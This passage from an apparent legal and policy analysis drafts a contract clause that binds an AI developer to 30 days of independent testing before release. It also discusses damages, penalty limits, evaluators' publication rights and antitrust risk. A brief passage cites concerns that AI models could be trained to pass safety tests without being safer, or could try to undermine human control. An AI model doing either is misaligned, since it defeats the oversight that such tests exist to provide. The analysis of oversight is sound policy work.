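The first and fourth steps are difficult for a promise to the public. English law has the deed poll, a deed that one party signs in favour of people it names or describes. The developer could sign one in favour of "every organisation with a paid subscription", and any subscriber could then sue on it. Most American states have no close equivalent. Pennsylvania is an exception. Under a 1927 statute, a signed promise is binding without consideration if it includes a statement that the signer intends to be legally bound.

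### A model clause

In the hospital's contract, the website promise could become:

> 1. The Developer promises the Hospital that, from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, it will not release a New Model until the Tester has had access to the release version for 30 days and has sent the Hospital a certificate stating the dates of access.
> 2. No law in force today requires this access. The Hospital pays $100,000 of its annual fee for this access.
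> 3. The Developer may not redact, delay or withhold the certificate.
> 4. For each day of access short of 30, the Developer will pay the Hospital $20,000, which is the parties' estimate of the daily cost of a substitute model. The Hospital may also ask a court to stop the release.
> 5. The Developer may release sooner only if the Hospital agrees in a signed document, or if the Tester certifies that the New Model fixes a dangerous flaw in a model already in use.
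> 6. This clause overrides the rest of the contract, including its limits on liability, its arbitration terms and the Developer's right to change its terms.

Paragraph 1 names the promisee and sets the test for a breach. The words "release version" stop the developer from giving testers an early version and selling a different one. Read strictly, they also restart the 30 days after every small change, so the developer would reasonably ask for an exception for fixes that the tester requests. The contract should also define "Release" to include any preview open to customers, and "Tester" as a named organisation with a named substitute, so that one tester's collapse doesn't block every launch.

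Paragraph 2 mostly serves as evidence. The hospital's $2 million a year would be consideration for the promise anyway, but assigning a share of it to the testing gives a judge a figure for what the testing was worth. The statement about the law doesn't bind a court, which can read the statutes itself. If the developer has already put the 30 days in its SB 53 framework, the statement is false and the parties should delete it, but the promise is still binding.

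The certificate in paragraphs 1 and 3 lets the hospital verify compliance. If the developer launches a model before a certificate has arrived, the hospital knows about the breach that day.

Paragraph 5 limits changes and rules out informal ones. Paragraph 6 is as important as any before it because, without it, a developer using standard terms like Anthropic's could exclude liability for the cost of a substitute and remove the whole clause on 30 days' notice.

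### What a court would award without a fixed sum

Suppose the developer releases a model after 10 days of testing and the model works well. Contract damages compensate for loss, and American courts require the claimant to prove the loss with reasonable certainty. The hospital has lost some protection against a risk that never materialised. It might recover about $67,000, two thirds of the $100,000 it paid for testing, or it might get only nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar. If the model does cause harm, the hospital has to prove that the missing 20 days of testing would have revealed the fault.

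Courts occasionally take away the gain from a breach instead. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had used more river water than an agreement between the states allowed. The US Supreme Court ordered it to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and, because it had knowingly risked a breach, another $1.8 million of its gain. In England, the House of Lords let the Crown take the royalties a publisher still owed the spy George Blake for a book he had promised not to write. Both courts treated the remedy as exceptional, so the hospital couldn't count on it.

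An order to stop the release would suit the hospital better. American judges normally grant one only if money would be inadequate, and they have good reason to think it would be when nobody can measure the loss. English judges are reluctant to order a company to carry on an activity. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket reopen, although its lease required it to stay open, partly because the courts might have had to supervise the business for years. English judges much more readily order a company to keep a promise not to do something. That's why the model clause says the developer "will not release" a model before testing, which a court can enforce without supervising the developer. The hospital still has to reach a judge before the launch, so it would be sensible to also require the developer to announce each release date two weeks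 ahead.

### The payment that removes the gain

Suppose the developer earns $5 million by releasing a model 20 days early, and the hospital discovers such breaches half the time. On average, the developer then pays half the sum the contract fixes. To cancel the gain, that sum has to be $5 million ÷ 0.5 = $10 million, or $500,000 for each day the release is early.

At exactly $10 million the developer breaks even, so the sum has to be slightly higher to deter it. The break-even sum also depends heavily on the chance of discovery. It rises to $50 million if the chance is one in ten and falls to about $5.6 million if it is nine in ten. If the chance of discovery stays at its original level but the hospital wins only four out of five of the cases it discovers, the break-even sum is $12.5 million.

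An American court would probably refuse to enforce the $10 million. Under section 356 of the Restatement, liquidated damages must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. The difficulty of proof helps the hospital, but the $10 million is based on the developer's profit and its chance of escaping, not on the hospital's loss. California, whose law probably governs the contract, presumes that such sums are valid between businesses, but its courts still require a reasonable relationship to the range of harm that the parties could have expected. If a judge struck out the sum as a penalty, the hospital could recover only ordinary damages, perhaps the $67,000.

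English law is more generous. *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015) concerned a businessman who sold control of a Middle Eastern advertising group, broke his promise not to compete with it, and lost the final instalments of the price. The UK Supreme Court upheld the terms and ruled that a sum is a penalty only if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in performance. In a case decided with it, the court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park by nearly an hour. The parking company had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free. A hospital's interest in its patients' safety is at least as strong, and the judges presume that well-advised companies know their own interests. Even so, an English judge could well find $10 million excessive, because it is five times the hospital's annual fee.

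The model clause's $20,000 a day is much safer. Over 20 missing days it comes to $400,000, which is what the hospital's substitute cost in the earlier example. One such clause would barely deter a developer that stands to gain $5 million, because with a 50% chance of discovery it would expect to pay only $200,000. But if 25 hospitals had the same clause and similar costs, they would collect $10 million in total, and each could justify its $400,000 by its own costs.

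Better verification achieves the same effect for less money. If the certificate makes discovery nearly certain, the total falls to $5 million, which 13 hospitals would cover.

The state's penalty has the same weakness as a single hospital's. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a developer with a 50% chance of discovery would expect to pay at most $500,000 for one violation, a tenth of its gain. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day, so the maximum for one violation is about 13 minutes' revenue. OpenAI made a large loss that quarter, but the fine would still be small. How a court counts violations could matter more than the cap. If each of the 20 missing days were a separate violation, the maximum would be $20 million and the early release would no longer be profitable.

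### Evaluators who can publish what they find

The hospital's certificate is useful only if the tester is free to send it. A year ago, OpenAI's contracts would not have allowed that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints contract excerpts that require an evaluator to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. They also treat the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract as OpenAI's confidential information.

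Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the evaluator much more freedom. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. OpenAI made narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. One of them, the research lab Transluce, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

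| | OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to publish | OpenAI | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce, but it can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the developer can have removed | Anything confidential | Preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
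| What the evaluator can say about the cuts | Nothing without approval | Whether it thinks they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to ask its four assessors to delay publication. Transluce can take a dispute to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce isn't taking payment for the six-week pilot.

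A right to publish conclusions can be worth less if the company can redact the evidence behind them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could speed up other developers. For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than redacting only the preset categories it announced in October. METR could disclose that there were redactions, describe which important evidence was missing, and disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

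The model clause avoids most of this trouble because the certificate contains only dates and the name of a model. The fact that testing began on 3 May is not a trade secret, so a developer can safely give up the right to redact it.

An evaluator's access is harder to secure than its right to publish. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, negotiated a right to explain the limits on its work in public, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo has already used that right to say that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a firm finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Publicity may embarrass OpenAI without getting Apollo more access. A contract could secure that access by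 listing the models and records the evaluator must receive.

Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't meet that pledge, and Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Several researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of them could sue to enforce the pledge, because Altman made it to nobody in particular and asked for nothing in return.

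*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and that its staff have close social ties to AI companies. A contract could address part of this by requiring the developer to give 90 days' notice before ending access and to tell its customers at once. But it can't make an evaluator eager to sue a company whose cooperation it needs for its next report, which is a good reason to give the right to sue to the hospital and use the evaluator as a witness.

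### Promises between rivals

Developers often say they would do more for safety if their competitors did the same. If they exchanged promises, they would supply the consideration a contract needs, and each would have a rival with a strong reason to watch for breaches. But US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court won't enforce an illegal contract. An agreement among the leading developers to hold back every model for 30 days would limit what they sell and when.

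A safety motive is not a reliable defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Agreements between rivals can also make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

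In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Such an agreement will be hard to prove. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Executives who publicly favour the same policy may simply share an opinion or want the government to act. Antitrust law also generally protects competitors who lobby together for a new law.

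The subscribers' suit would be stronger if the companies had followed the seven steps in an agreement with one another. A signed exchange of promises, with dates and payments for breach, would prove the agreement that the subscribers now have to infer. Developers can reduce the risk of such a suit by making separate promises to a customer or a government that don't depend on what a rival does. The carmakers signed separate contracts with California, though the Justice Department still investigated how they had reached their common terms.

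Rival developers can cooperate on some safety work. Agreeing on how to test models for help with biological weapons restricts competition much less than agreeing on when to launch them. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The Justice Department, for example, will review a proposed project and say whether it currently intends to challenge the project. If a joint research venture notifies the government, a federal statute also limits a successful claimant's damages to its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

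### Would binding terms discourage promises?

A developer's lawyer who reads the model clause might advise the company to promise nothing, or to return to vague wording such as "we value outside testing". Anthropic's old promise to pause was probably unenforceable, yet its February rewrite moved to what The Greek Courier (2026) quotes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. The rewrite is therefore weak evidence that enforceable wording discourages promises, but it shows that a developer may retreat from a burdensome promise even when it faces little legal risk.

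The mathematical model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) supports binding promises, though some of its assumptions are awkward. In it, two developers race for a large prize. A developer that skips safety work moves *s* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that makes it lose everything. When *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), both developers would do better if both were safe, but competition pushes them to skip safety work. If skipping it makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, that range runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster. Below that range, everyone in the model does better by taking the risk.

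Punishing all unsafe work does harm when the risk is low. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to promise safety, and punish only those who break that promise. This produces more safety in the dangerous range than punishment alone and leaves useful risk-taking untouched. They found that voluntary promises need some enforcement to work.

Developers in the model can't choose a vaguer promise, so its results don't bear directly on the lawyer's advice. The model's safe players act safely only when the other side has promised to as well. That condition gives everyone a reason to promise, but antitrust law makes this kind of bargain between rivals risky.

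Under a contract, a customer can pay the developer to accept the legal risk of a precise promise. SB 53 offers no such reward for precision. A hospital, for example, could offer $100,000 a year for a precise promise and nothing for a slogan. If the developer refuses at any price, the hospital learns that it should not rely on the promise on the developer's website. Developers will still drop some public promises, which will reduce useful pressure from journalists and employees. A developer can limit that loss by publishing its wider goals separately and labelling them as goals.

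A stronger objection is that a binding commitment can be too rigid. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers may have taught their models to do well on the existing tests without making them safer. A three-year promise to pass one of those tests could soon be worthless, and the developer would still have to spend money on passing the test.

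This is a reason to be careful about what the contract fixes. The model clause fixes the tester's access and time but lets the tester choose the tests, so better methods don't require a new contract. The clause also ends after three years and has an exception for urgent repairs. However, a tester could spend the 30 days on poor tests and still issue a valid certificate. The hospital can reduce that risk by choosing a good tester and asking it to publish an account of its methods, but it can't get a guarantee that the model is safe.
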